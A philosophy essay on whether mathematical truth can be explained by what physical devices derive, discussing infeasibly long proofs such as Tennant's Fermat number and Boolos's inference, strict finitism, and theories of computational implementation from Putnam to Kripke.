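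All this explains why theories fit the observations that physicists used to choose them, but it doesn't fully explain why they also fit new ones. A list of the nine angles and results would match the nine shots perfectly, but it would be no help with a shot at 45 degrees. The computer would give an answer for 45 degrees that would probably be right. That requires the gun to behave in a regular way that a few axioms can capture, and if it didn't, adjusting the axioms wouldn't help.

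But platonists face this problem too. If they think the equations describe abstract objects, they still have to explain why bullets behave like those objects. So once formalists can explain how formulas get their meaning, the usefulness of mathematics gives them little reason to become platonists.

Szabó can't guarantee that mathematics will do no harm. If a theory makes a false prediction, Szabó thinks any part of it may be to blame. We would probably revise the physical axioms first, then the meanings of the formulas, then the mathematical axioms, and finally the logic. The rules that confuse 0 and 1 would soon fail such a test. A bridge designer can trust the usual rules because they have worked so far, which is enough for many practical purposes. But for Szabó, even a proof that mathematics is conservative would be another fallible prediction about a formal system.

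Another problem with Szabó's definition of meaning is that it requires a theory's formulas to match the facts in every case. Suppose the computer predicts a hit at 45 degrees and the bullet misses. We would normally say that we understood the prediction and that it was false. Szabó says instead that the condition for meaning has failed for the whole theory, so neither the prediction nor its negation means anything. Until someone finds a better theory, the miss is a "brute phenomenon" that we can't express. This is hard to believe, because nineteenth-century astronomers understood what Newton's theory predicted about Mercury's orbit, which is how they discovered that the planet doesn't quite follow it. Szabó could avoid the problem by requiring only a strong correlation between formulas and facts, so that a theory could keep its meaning despite some false predictions.

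That change would not help with sentences that the system can neither derive nor refute, because the definition requires the system to derive each formula in the family or its negation. Szabó accepts this, and says it is debatable in what sense Gödel's sentence has any meaning. The same applies to the sentence that the 215-state machine never halts, since ZF derives neither it nor its negation if ZF is 1-consistent. Lean's rules do derive it, so on Szabó's definition it might have a meaning in Lean although it has none in ZF. But a laptop could be programmed to follow the machine's table. Whether the laptop reaches the halt instruction within the next hour is as much a physical fact as whether a bullet hits a plate, and someone who works in ZF understands that the sentence implies it won't.

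## Proofs too long for any machine to run

Physico-formalism works best for derivations that some device has carried out, but many derivations are too long for any device. If a mathematical sentence is true only when something actually derives it, even a one-line sentence can lack a truth value because its proof is too long to fit in the universe.

### Formulas and proofs as physical marks

In their 1947 paper, Goodman and Quine tried to manage with finitely many physical objects, and they were willing to do without proofs that nobody writes down. They compared the formulas of ordinary mathematics to the beads of an abacus, calling them "convenient computational aids which need involve no question of truth" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism). They thought people understand mathematics by understanding the rules for written marks, so they needed definitions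 of "formula" and "proof" that mention only marks.

The usual definition of a formula relies on sets. A formula is anything that belongs to every set that contains the simplest formulas and everything the rules form from the set's members. Induction follows from this definition. If the simplest formulas have some property and the rules preserve it, then the things with that property form one of these sets, so every formula has the property.

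Goodman and Quine instead started with a finished inscription and looked at its parts. They assumed that any marks, however scattered, together make up another physical object, so a proof can be a single object even if its lines are in different notebooks. A formula is then an inscription whose parts fit together in the right way.

Without sets, they could not use induction, so nothing justified the "and so on" in their argument about formulas. They had the same problem when they tried to show that the premises and conclusions of a proof come in the expected order. Alan Weir, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, points out that their argument generalises over every possible number of axioms in a proof, then makes a sequence of selections. That seems to presuppose truths about all numbers and a form of the axiom of choice.

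Even with these arguments repaired, the project would cover only the proofs that exist as marks. Quine soon gave it up and became a platonist of sorts.

### Is 2^(2^(2^(2^(2^2)))) + 1 prime?

The philosopher Neil Tennant used this question in 1997 to show what such a view leaves out. Here a^b means a to the power b. Working outwards from the innermost pair of 2s, we get 4, then 16, then 65,536, then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. Tennant's number is 2 raised to this last number, plus 1, so it has about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁷ digits.

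It is one of the Fermat numbers, Fₙ = 2^(2^n) + 1, with n = 65,536. Fermat thought all these numbers were prime, but in 1732 Euler found that 641 divides F₅. The Prime Pages' *Fermat number* explains that finding this divisor takes only two trial divisions if one knows that every divisor of F₅ has the form 128k + 1, because the first two primes of that form are 257 and 641.

We can confirm Euler's result without writing out F₅. We start with 2 and square it five times, keeping only the remainder on division by 641 each time. The remainders are 4, 16, 256, 154 and 640. So 2³² leaves a remainder of 640, which means 641 divides 2³² + 1.

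The same method would give a short disproof for Tennant's number if anyone found a factor. Every divisor has the form k × 2⁶⁵⁵³⁸ + 1, so a factor would have at least 19,729 digits and might fit on a few pages. A laptop could check it with 65,536 squarings. Such a search has succeeded for a number far larger than Tennant's. In October 2020, FermatSearch, a project that records factors of Fermat numbers, announced that Ryan Propper had found a factor of F₁₈₂₃₃₉₅₄.

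Nobody seems to have found a factor of F₆₅₅₃₆. According to a June 2022 comment on sequence A004249 in the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* (OEIS), it is unknown whether the number is composite. None of the factors that FermatSearch announced between then and December 2025 divides it.

Tennant's number belongs to the series 2^2 + 1, 2^(2^2) + 1, 2^(2^(2^2)) + 1 and so on. According to MathWorld, an anonymous writer proposed that these numbers are all prime, and John Selfridge refuted this in 1953 by showing that F₁₆, the number just before Tennant's in the series, is composite. If falsity requires an actual disproof, "F₁₆ is prime" is false only because someone disproved it. If nobody ever had, it would have been neither true nor false, even though F₁₆ has a factor of only nine digits, 825,753,601.

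A number can be proved composite without anyone finding a factor. Yamasaki, a mathematician at Kyoto, lists the Fermat numbers F₂₀ and F₂₄ as composite with no known prime factor as of 2017. Mathematicians know they are composite from a test that Théophile Pépin found in 1877. The test starts with 3 and squares it 2ⁿ − 1 times, keeping only the remainder on division by Fₙ each time. Fₙ is prime if and only if the last remainder is Fₙ − 1. For F₂ = 17, three squarings give 9, 13 and 16, so 17 is prime.

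Pépin's test took about half a year for F₂₄ in 1999. It was still too slow for F₃₃, which has more than 2.5 billion digits and is the first undecided case according to The Prime Pages' *Fermat Divisors*. For F₆₅₅₃₆, the test would take about 2 × 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ squarings. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations on 10⁹⁰ bits in its history. Even if it performed another 10¹²⁰ operations for each of those operations, the total would be only about 10²⁴⁰.

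Tennant's question could still have a short answer. A rough probabilistic argument suggests that F₀ to F₄ are the only Fermat primes, and a general proof of this would also cover Tennant's number, so his example might no longer work.

Gödel's methods give an example that doesn't depend on luck. Let K be Tennant's number, and construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "L has no derivation in PA with fewer than K symbols". If such a derivation existed, PA could also prove by calculation that it exists, and so derive ¬L. So if PA is consistent, L has no derivation that short, and L is true. PA does derive L, by ruling out the finitely many shorter strings one by one, but that derivation has at least K symbols, so nobody will ever write it down.

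### Boolos's curious inference

L has a short proof in a stronger system, namely PA with the axiom that PA is consistent. In 1987 the logician George Boolos found a striking case of the same kind in pure logic. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out its five premises, which hold for all n and x:

1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
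4. D1
5. If Dx, then Dsx.

The conclusion is Df(ssss1, ssss1). If we read s as "the number after", ssss1 is 5, so the conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The premises make f grow very fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. Tennant's number is therefore f(3, 6) + 1. f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos.

The inference is valid, and the obvious derivation is easy to carry out for small numbers. To show that f(2, 2) has D, we use the first three premises to get f(2, 2) = f(1, s1) = ssf(1, 1) = sss1. Then we apply premise 5 three times, going from D1 to Ds1, Dss1 and Dsss1. The corresponding derivation for f(5, 5) applies premise 5 once for every number below f(5, 5). Boolos proved that even the shortest derivation of the conclusion in a standard textbook system for first-order logic has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which he considered too many for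 "any actual or conceivable creature or device" to write down.

In second-order logic, which can also generalise about collections, there is a derivation of a page or two:

1. Call a collection inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection. N is itself inductive.
2. f(1, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, sx), by premise 2. So f(1, x) is in N for every x in N.
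3. Suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. f(sn, 1) is s1, which is in N. If f(sn, x) is in N, then so is f(n, f(sn, x)), which is f(sn, sx) by premise 3. So f(sn, x) is in N for every x in N.
4. By induction on n, f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too.
5. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive collection. So everything in N has D, including f(5, 5).

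Ketland split the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL quickly verified each of them.

A formalist who accepts only actual derivations can say that the conclusion is true in the second-order system and not in the first-order one. That is consistent, but formalists also want mathematics to be conservative, never taking us beyond what follows from our premises by logic. If "follows" means that an actual first-order derivation exists, Boolos's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, and by reasoning about collections we have gone beyond logic.

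Everyday reasoning raises the same problem. Ketland's *Some more curious inferences* (2005) describes a room with 100 people, each of whom lives in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street. At least two of them must share a house. We can express this inference without numbers, using phrases such as "there is" and "different from", but Ketland estimates that its shortest first-order derivation probably has more than 10⁸ symbols. People who know no mathematics find the conclusion obvious. Ketland argues that nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist, cannot justify believing that such inferences are valid.

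A derivation of 10⁸ symbols, as in this example, is no longer out of reach. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that the AI model Claude took eleven days to put the proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean. Even at ten characters a line, that is 1.3 × 10⁸ characters. But a nominalist can't have needed better computers to know that two of the people share a house, and no computer will ever get through the first-order version of Boolos's inference.

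### Accepting the gaps

Strict finitists hold that the only formulas and proofs that exist are those short enough for people to handle. Alexander Yessenin-Volpin defended a version of this view in the 1960s. A formalist who adopts it can say that a sentence with no feasible proof or disproof has no truth value.

No computable function of a theorem's length limits how long its shortest derivation in Peano arithmetic (PA) can be. If one did, a machine could find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by checking every string up to the limit. No machine can do this, so even the shortest derivations of some theorems are enormously longer than the theorems themselves.

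Tennant's sentence is also unlikely to lack a truth value. Tennant's number either leaves a remainder when divided by every number between 1 and itself, or it doesn't. There are finitely many divisions, each of the same kind as dividing 17 by 3. If large cases differ from small ones, the strict finitist should be able to say roughly where the difference begins. The continuum hypothesis, by contrast, concerns arbitrary infinite sets, and someone may reasonably think that there is no fact about it.

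Dummett argued in 1975 that strict finitism is incoherent. A row with one stroke is short enough to write down, and adding one stroke to such a row never seems to make it too long. By induction, every row is short enough to write down. To avoid this conclusion, a strict finitist has to restrict induction or accept that one extra stroke can make a row too long. Better computers would also keep moving the boundary, as the Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem has done.

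Weir also thinks that abbreviations make strict finitism incoherent. The expression for Tennant's number fits on a line, but the full numeral it abbreviates, with an s for each unit, will never exist. If we allow formulas most of whose parts don't exist, we can't define "formula" by building up from the simplest ones, or prove even very simple facts about formulas. A strict finitist could treat the exponents as basic symbols, so that all the parts of this expression exist. But mathematicians keep introducing new abbreviations, and to show that a new one is harmless, they usually have to reason about what it abbreviates.

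### Azzouni's missing derivations

Jody Azzouni tried to keep ordinary mathematics without requiring anyone to write derivations. In 2004 he proposed that ordinary proofs "indicate" formal derivations, which may belong to different formal systems. An ancient Greek proof in geometry can indicate a derivation that logicians first write down in the twenty-first century. Some of these derivations may be too long for anyone to write. Azzouni, who doesn't believe in abstract objects, says they need not exist, but he still holds that they explain why mathematicians agree about which proofs are correct.

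It is hard to see how derivations that don't exist could explain the agreement among mathematicians, who can't notice them or be influenced by them. Shared training and the habit of asking for more detail at doubtful steps would explain it better. Azzouni himself came to dislike the view. In 2009 he wrote that he kept falling, "against my will", into thinking that mathematicians were sensitive to a background of nonexistent derivations, and he moved to an account of mathematical reasoning that no longer looks formalist.

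The proposal explains truth even less well. Neither "Tennant's number is prime" nor its negation has a derivation that exists as a physical object. If one of the two sentences is true because of the derivation it would have, something must distinguish that missing derivation from the other.

### Weir's concrete proofs

In Weir's own formalism, a mathematical sentence is, to a first approximation, true if there is a concrete derivation of it and false if there is a concrete derivation of its negation. But Weir denies that the sentence *means* that such a derivation exists.

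Weir compares this with "It's hot now". Whether that sentence is true depends on where and when someone says it. But the speaker can understand it without knowing the place or the time, and it doesn't mean the same as a sentence that names a place and a date. Similarly, he holds that a concrete proof can make "sin²θ + cos²θ = 1" true, although the sentence is not about proofs.

Weir's view answers one objection to Curry, that topologists make conjectures about spaces and not about strings of symbols. Weir takes these conjectures to mean what they seem to mean. He also avoids the claim, made by Landsman and Singh, that 7 + 5 = 12 is not true.

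Weir appeals to idealisation to deal with sentences that have no concrete proof or disproof. Formalists who deny that abstract objects exist still assert that there are infinitely many primes, because they have a concrete proof of it. He argues that they can assert on the same basis that there are infinitely many formulas and proofs. On this view, Goodman and Quine were wrong to think that formalists must describe proofs only in terms of marks that actually exist. If formalists also have a concrete proof that truth in some part of mathematics coincides with provability in this idealised sense, Weir thinks they can count a sentence there as true even if nobody will ever write out its proof.

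The parallel between numbers and proofs is fair, since anyone who accepts general statements about numbers because they have been proved has little reason to reject similar statements about derivations. The approach also deals well with Boolos's inference. His second-order argument is short, and with the completeness theorem it gives a concrete proof that a first-order derivation exists. A formalist can therefore assert that the derivation exists in the same spirit as "There are infinitely many primes".

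Tennant's sentence is harder. There is a concrete proof that PA derives either the sentence or its negation, since Pépin's test is only a long calculation. So Weir can assert that one of them has an idealised proof. But "The sentence has an idealised proof" is itself a mathematical statement, and it has no concrete proof unless someone answers Tennant's question. If only concrete proofs ultimately make mathematical statements true, nothing makes it true that the sentence has an idealised proof, and nothing makes it true that its negation has one. Idealisation lets a formalist say that the question has an answer, but it provides nothing that could determine which.

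Weir also sees no reason to restrict idealisation to finite formulas and proofs. Allowing infinite ones might settle many more sentences, but a formalist who allows them is no longer talking about what a machine can derive.

### What a machine would derive

A defender of the thesis can instead count A as true if a machine that follows the rules *would* derive A, given enough time and memory, even if no such machine exists. Such a machine would finish Pépin's test on F₆₅₅₃₆, so either Tennant's sentence or its negation is true. It would also derive L and the conclusion of Boolos's inference. The proposal is attractive because we make similar claims about things that never happen. A glass that never left its cupboard may still have been fragile, meaning roughly that it would have broken if someone had dropped it.

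The glass would have broken because it had a certain structure, and the laws of nature determine what happens when things with that structure hit the floor. But the machine wouldn't fit in our universe. It would need about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ bits to store a single remainder in Pépin's test, and Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe is 10⁹⁰ bits. Under the actual laws, so much matter in one place would collapse under its own weight. So we have to imagine a much larger universe, probably with other laws, and the facts about our own electronics don't determine how a computer would behave there, where it might melt or print nonsense.

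The defender will reply that we should ignore such cases and imagine a physical machine that follows its table at every step. But then what the machine would print depends only on its table, its starting tape and the result of a correct run. That result is a mathematical fact about the abstract Turing machine, and it is the fact that the conditional was supposed to explain.

The problem is worse if the machine is impossible in the strictest sense. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, a conditional about what would happen is true if its second part holds in the possible situations most like ours in which its first part holds. If the first part holds in no possible situation, the conditional is automatically true. It would then be true both that the machine would print "prime" and that it would print "composite".

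The best reply appeals to laws and dispositions. Physicists describe how a pendulum would swing without friction, though no such pendulum exists, and their claims are about physics even when derived mathematically. A memory cell is disposed to keep its charge, and a logic gate to give a certain output for each input. A long run consists only of steps like these. In a row of dominoes, the last would fall because each would knock over the next, not because of any fact about numbers. The defender can therefore say that the dispositions of parts found in ordinary computers determine what a much larger machine made of such parts would do.

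This accounts well for each step. But two people could agree about all these dispositions, and so about what every part would do in any situation, and still disagree about whether the machine would end by printing "prime" or "composite". Their disagreement would be about the result of some 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ squarings.

We can settle a disagreement about a short calculation by checking its steps. If someone tests whether 641 divides F₅ and ends with 639 instead of 640, one of the five squarings must be wrong, and we can look for it. Nobody could search the run for F₆₅₅₃₆ like this. We are still sure that a run with the wrong result would contain a first wrong step, but we know this by induction on the number of steps, not by examining a computer's parts.

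The defender may answer that the dispositions necessitate one of the results, whether or not anyone can work out which. This is plausible, and it would give Tennant's sentence a truth value. But the necessity has to hold for anything that follows the table, whatever it is made of. It can't depend on the laws of our universe, which don't allow the machine, and it can't consist in a machine deriving the result from a description of the parts, because no machine could finish that derivation either. Leng takes a very similar necessity as basic, and she doesn't try to explain mathematical truth in terms of machines. A defender who relies on it explains what the machine would print by what must follow from its table, although the derivability thesis was supposed to explain what follows by what a machine can derive.

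## What makes a device run one formal system rather than another

A physical computer has wires, voltages and silicon, but no axioms or table of instructions. We say it follows a certain table, or derives theorems of Peano arithmetic, because we match its physical states with symbols. Anyone who explains mathematical truth by what devices derive therefore has to explain what makes some of these matches right and others wrong.

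The problem arises even for a single logic gate with two inputs and one output. Each of these can have a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the gate behaves as follows:

| One input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

One kind of logic gate outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0, this gate computes AND. If the meanings are swapped, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950.

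Suppose we connect a wire, A, to one input, and to the other input through an inverter, which turns high into low and low into high. One input is then always low, so the output is always low too. The circuit computes "A and not A", which is always false, if high means 1, but it computes "A or not A", which is always true, if low means 1. Measuring the voltages more carefully won't help us choose between these readings. Looking at the rest of the device leaves the same problem, because even if a high voltage makes a screen show the numeral 1, that numeral is a shape that people have learned to read in a certain way.

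### A rock that runs any program

Implementation is the relation between a device and the abstract machine it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the simplest account of it to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. On this account, implementation is a mapping from the device's physical states to the states of the abstract machine. Many physical states can map to one abstract state. For example, all voltages between 1.0 and 1.5 can count as the same state. The mapping must also fit the machine's table, so if the table leads from state s to state t, then whenever the device is in a physical state assigned to s, it must go into one assigned to t.

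If any assignment of physical states to formal states counts, implementation is far too easy. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun, and its temperature rises from T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If we assign T and T + 2 to 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 to 1, the rock implements a machine that alternates between 0 and 1.

In 1988 Putnam generalised this to finite automata without input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states and no tape. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, explains the argument with an automaton that goes from state A to B, back to A, and to B again:

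1. Take a rock and any period of time. Light, gravity and vibrations from its surroundings constantly affect the rock, and Putnam argues that because of them it never returns to exactly the same physical state during the period.
2. Divide the period into four intervals. Let r₁ be the collection of physical states that the rock passes through in the first interval, and define r₂, r₃ and r₄ in the same way for the others. Since the rock never returns to a state, these collections don't overlap.
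3. Assign all the states in r₁ and r₃ to A, and all the states in r₂ and r₄ to B.
4. The rock now goes from A to B to A to B, as the automaton's table requires.

The same construction works for any other automaton of this kind and for almost any object that interacts with its surroundings. Sprevak points out that a single state of an ordinary computer can cover many different electrical signals in different places, so it isn't obviously cheating to lump r₁ and r₃ together, even if they have nothing in common.

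The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that we could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, and Searle thought that some pattern in their motion must have the right structure. He didn't prove this, but the philosopher Jack Copeland later proved a version of the claim.

If a device implemented a machine whenever we could assign the device's states to the machine's steps, devices would be no use to a defender of the derivability thesis. The first million steps of a machine that lists PA's theorems are a finite sequence of states, so we could assign a rock's states to them and say that the rock had derived those theorems. But we would already have to know what the abstract machine does at each step to set up the assignment, so the rock would contribute only a supply of different states.

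Copeland objects to these mappings for a similar reason. In a genuine case, we choose the mapping first and then use it to predict what the device will do. Putnam starts with the finished computation and divides up the rock's history to fit it. Szabó's invented pairing of gunshots with a computer's answers has the same fault, because nobody could have used it to predict the next shot.

### Chalmers's stricter conditions

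The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that a mapping is genuine only if the device's causal structure mirrors the structure of the computation. Each physical state must reliably cause the next, so that one extra photon wouldn't upset the sequence. The device must also be one that would have behaved correctly in situations that never arose. An adding machine, for example, must be able to do sums that nobody gives it. The rock in the sun fails this test because a rock at temperature T will cool down in the evening instead of warming up.

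Many philosophers thought that this condition was enough to exclude the rock, but Chalmers himself showed in 1996 that it is not. Suppose we attach a clock to the rock, along with a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton with three states, in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. We can assign its states like this:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
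| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the automaton never enters state C. But if someone had set the dial to 2, the device would have started in C and gone to A, as the table requires. The clock is reliable, so the transitions are reliable too. We can cover any number of unvisited states by adding dial positions.

Chalmers next considers requiring the right inputs and outputs. If a word processor has to accept keystrokes and produce written text, Searle's wall isn't one. But this condition barely constrains what happens inside the device. With a few additions, such as a tape recorder that stores the inputs, a device that implements one automaton also implements every other automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

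A defender of the derivability thesis could perhaps accept that a device can run more than one formal system at once. If we add p(e, p(e, e)) = e to the axioms for groups, we get a different formal system with exactly the same theorems. A device that lists these theorems might count as running both systems, and the same sentences would be derivable in each.

Chalmers wants more than this, because cognitive scientists care about how a brain reaches an answer as well as what the answer is. He treats the abstract machine's state as a list of separate components and requires each component to have its own part of the device. For a Turing machine, one part of the device has to correspond to the machine's internal state and a separate part to each square of the tape. These parts also have to affect one another as the table describes. A clock and a dial don't have nearly enough structure for this.

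Sprevak replies that the new condition still leaves out some of what is distinctive about a Turing machine. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, a Turing machine has to pass through every square in between. In Chalmers's general format, any component can depend directly on any other, and nothing distinguishes the tape from the part that reads it. Sprevak also thinks Putnam's problem returns despite the new condition.

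Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini instead require all the physical states assigned to a given abstract state to be equally informative about what the computation will do next. The warming rock fails this test. If we know that its temperature is T + 2, we can tell that this is the second 0 in the sequence, which we couldn't learn from the abstract state 0 alone.

These conditions give good reasons to deny that a rock derives theorems. But they don't settle whether the logic gate computes AND or OR. It behaves reliably on both readings, even in cases that don't arise, and it has a separate wire for each input. Chalmers can accept this, since he doesn't claim that a device implements only one computation. But someone who wants to know whether a device's output means "true" or "false" needs something else to decide between the readings.

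### Descriptions and observers

The way we use our descriptions may determine which formal system a device runs. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, argues that a device implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the device. One of his examples is a model of an elevator with two floors and four buttons. The model has four states, such as "the door is closed and the elevator is on the first floor". To implement it, a device needs a door, buttons and two floors to travel between, as well as the right transitions between states, so a rock doesn't implement it, however we divide up the rock's history.

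This works because "door" and "floor" already have meanings. A model written in bare symbols doesn't describe anything until people interpret it, and Rescorla says scientific practice supplies the interpretation. If engineers use "1" for high voltage, then "this gate computes AND" is accurate and "this gate computes OR" is not. This is a sensible account of how engineers talk, but it makes the answer depend on their conventions as well as on the gate. Rescorla doesn't try to define implementation in more basic terms, and he thinks people can settle any remaining indeterminacy by stipulation.

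His account also has the awkward consequence that, strictly speaking, no laptop implements the theorem-listing machine. The machine has unlimited memory, which no laptop has, so it doesn't accurately describe any laptop. Rescorla compares such models to a physicist's frictionless surfaces, which are useful but inaccurate.

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, goes further and denies that there is any deep fact about what a device computes. He thinks people adopt a "computational stance" towards a device when it suits their purposes. We can describe a spring-driven clock as a timekeeper, a temperature detector or a doorstop, and none of these descriptions is privileged. We can also describe a stone as a computer, although we would gain very little by it.

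Schweizer argues against Chalmers's causal condition with a case like Turing's original one, a person working with pencil and paper. He takes a small Turing machine that adds a 1 to a row of 1s, and sketches the tape after each step until 01100 has become 01110. None of the sketches causes the next. The causes lie in the brain of the person who draws them, and may look nothing like the machine's table. We accept the sketches as a correct run because they follow the rules, even though we don't know how the person produced them.

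That is a fair description of how we check a finished run. The nine-line derivation of p(e, p(e, e)) = e is a derivation no matter who wrote it or why. But the derivability thesis also covers derivations that nobody has written, and we can't inspect those. To know what a person *would* write next, we need to know what causes them to write each step. We should then count the person as part of the device, since they look at each sketch before drawing the next, and a different sketch would have led them to draw something different.

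Schweizer's view also leaves unclear why the computational stance is so useful for laptops but not for stones. He answers that people built laptops for that purpose. But they succeeded only because laptops have a structure that lets us predict their behaviour from a short program, and laptops have that structure whether or not anyone takes the stance. The physical facts seem to rule out most descriptions of a laptop but leave a few, like the AND and OR descriptions of the gate, for people to choose between.

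### Kripke's adding machine

In unpublished talks in the early 1980s, Kripke raised a problem that remains even if we deal with rocks and walls. Addition is defined for infinitely many pairs of numbers, but an adding machine is finite and will eventually break. "Quaddition", a function Kripke invented, agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For any real machine, we can define a similar function whose limit is higher than any number the machine will ever add. Every answer the machine gives will then fit this function as well as it fits addition.

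The computer scientist Edward Stabler, who heard one of the talks, replied in 1987 with a very simple device, a wire that carries voltage pulses. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses it to argue for Kripke's side. If three pulses go in at one end of the wire, three come out at the other, so Stabler says it computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. But suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses and gives no output for more. It then fits another function, "quidentity", equally well. Quidentity returns numbers up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for anything larger.

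Stabler answers that if the wire went on operating normally for long enough, the laws of physics would guarantee the right output for every input. The philosopher Jeff Buechner objects that we can't say what "normally" means until we know what the wire is supposed to compute. Giving no output at eleven pulses is a limitation or a fault in an identity device, but it is correct in a quidentity device, which would need repair if it let eleven pulses through.

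The same problem arises when a part wears out. Suppose a joke shop sells a calculator that gives 13 for 7 + 5, and a worn circuit in an ordinary calculator makes it physically identical to the joke one. The joke calculator is still working properly, but the ordinary one is broken.

Some accounts of implementation can't make this distinction. If a device computes whatever function its causal structure mirrors, then the worn calculator correctly computes a function on which 7 and 5 give 13. Piccinini avoids this by defining a computer as a mechanism whose parts have functions to perform, so it miscomputes when the parts fail to perform them. But then something has to give the parts their functions. For a calculator, the obvious answer is its makers' purposes, which is also what Kripke concluded.

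This is a serious problem for the actual-device reading of the derivability thesis. On that reading, a sentence is true if a device running the right system prints it. We need to exclude the sentences that a device prints by mistake, but we can't identify a mistake just by examining the device. We have to compare what it printed with what it should have printed, and the most natural standard for that is what the axioms and rules allow.

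### The calculator that answers 5

Readers of the 2011 post on syntacticism argued about a similar case. The blogger asked why every calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has what we would consider a wiring fault. If arithmetic depended on the devices that carry it out, some device without a fault should disagree with ours.

One reader argued that a working calculator can't give 5 for 2 + 2, because we wouldn't count it as working. We would conclude that something was wrong with it and look for bad wiring or a programming error. We say that a calculator does arithmetic only when it gives 4. This is part of the reason all working calculators agree.

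The blogger pointed out that if we opened up the calculators that agree with us, we would rarely find a fault. They also imagined a calculator that gets only 2 + 2 wrong, until someone installs a patch that recognises this one question and displays 4. The blogger doubted that anyone would say the patch had made the machine do arithmetic, even though all its answers were now correct. The reader thought an expert might well accept the machine if nothing else seemed wrong with it.

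The blogger's best argument appealed to simplicity. Engineers can build a small device that adds large numbers because a short set of rules covers all the cases. A list of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to eight digits would need 10¹⁶ entries. A calculator can instead use eight copies of a unit that adds two digits and a carried 1 or 0, each of which has only 200 cases to cover. Arithmetic has this short description regardless of what anyone expects of calculators. The blogger said this was already true in ancient Rome, before people there knew about writing numbers in this way.

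We can rule out many of the alternatives to addition by examining a calculator's circuits. If the calculator switched to the answer 5 at some point well within its range, it would need an extra circuit to detect that point, and we could open it and check for one. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a general condition along these lines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we should prefer mappings that let a short program produce the computational description from the physical one.

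But simplicity doesn't help as much when the alternative matches the device's real limits. Stabler's wire needs no extra part to stop at ten pulses, so the most accurate description of it includes that limit, just as the most accurate description of a worn calculator includes the wear. To still call the worn calculator an adding machine, we have to prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one, and the calculator's physics doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up.

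The blogger seemed unwilling to allow for mistakes in this sense. They said that if a cosmic ray hits you while you are adding 2 and 2 and makes you answer 5, you have carried out a different computation, "2+2 with such-and-such a cosmic ray bitflip". On this view, everyone who carries out the same computation gets the same answer, but only because any difference in the answer counts as a difference in the computation.

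### Szabó's third step

Szabó thinks there are no abstract formal systems, so he can't say that a laptop makes a mistake when it departs from the one it represents. He argues for physico-formalism by claiming first that a laptop can represent a formal system, then that we know about derivations only through physical things such as laptops and brains, and finally that there is nothing beyond these things for them to represent.

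Curry thought that we reach the formal system itself by abstraction. We take several physical representations and ignore everything peculiar to each, such as the colour of the ink or the type of memory chip. Szabó asks what this involves:

1. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the physical devices. To separate their important features from the unimportant ones, we need a theory that describes all of them.
2. Within this theory, we can define when two devices have the same structure, and group together all those that do. The result of the abstraction is this group, or something that stands for it.
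3. But the theory needs a formal system of its own, M. We can use M only if it too exists physically, perhaps in a brain or on another computer.
4. So the whole procedure, including its result, takes place in M, which is one more physical device.

We could compare M with other devices, but we would need yet another theory on yet another device to do so. Szabó concludes that abstraction never takes us out of the physical world.

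The argument shows that we always use something physical when we *describe* what devices have in common. It doesn't follow that what we describe is inside the device we use. A geologist needs ink to write that two mountains have the same height, but they had the same height before anyone wrote about them. A platonist can likewise say that the formulas in M describe an abstract structure that doesn't depend on M. Szabó's physicalism rules out such a structure, but then the third step relies on physicalism and gives a platonist no new reason to accept physicalism.

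In a footnote to his 2023 paper, Szabó explains what we mean by saying that two laptops run the same system. He treats implementation as a similarity between two physical objects, which must consist of real regularities rather than an arbitrary pairing like Putnam's. He adds that we can think of this similarity only within a theory that faithfully describes both objects, and that the process by which someone forms such a theory is part of what makes the similarity a case of implementation.

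So he can say that two laptops run the same system if a good theory describes them as similar in the relevant ways. This is enough for most practical purposes. If both laptops print p(e, p(e, e)) = e, one in blue and one in black, the theory can leave out the colour. It can also count two laptops as similar when they use opposite voltages for 1, as long as it includes how each is wired to its screen.

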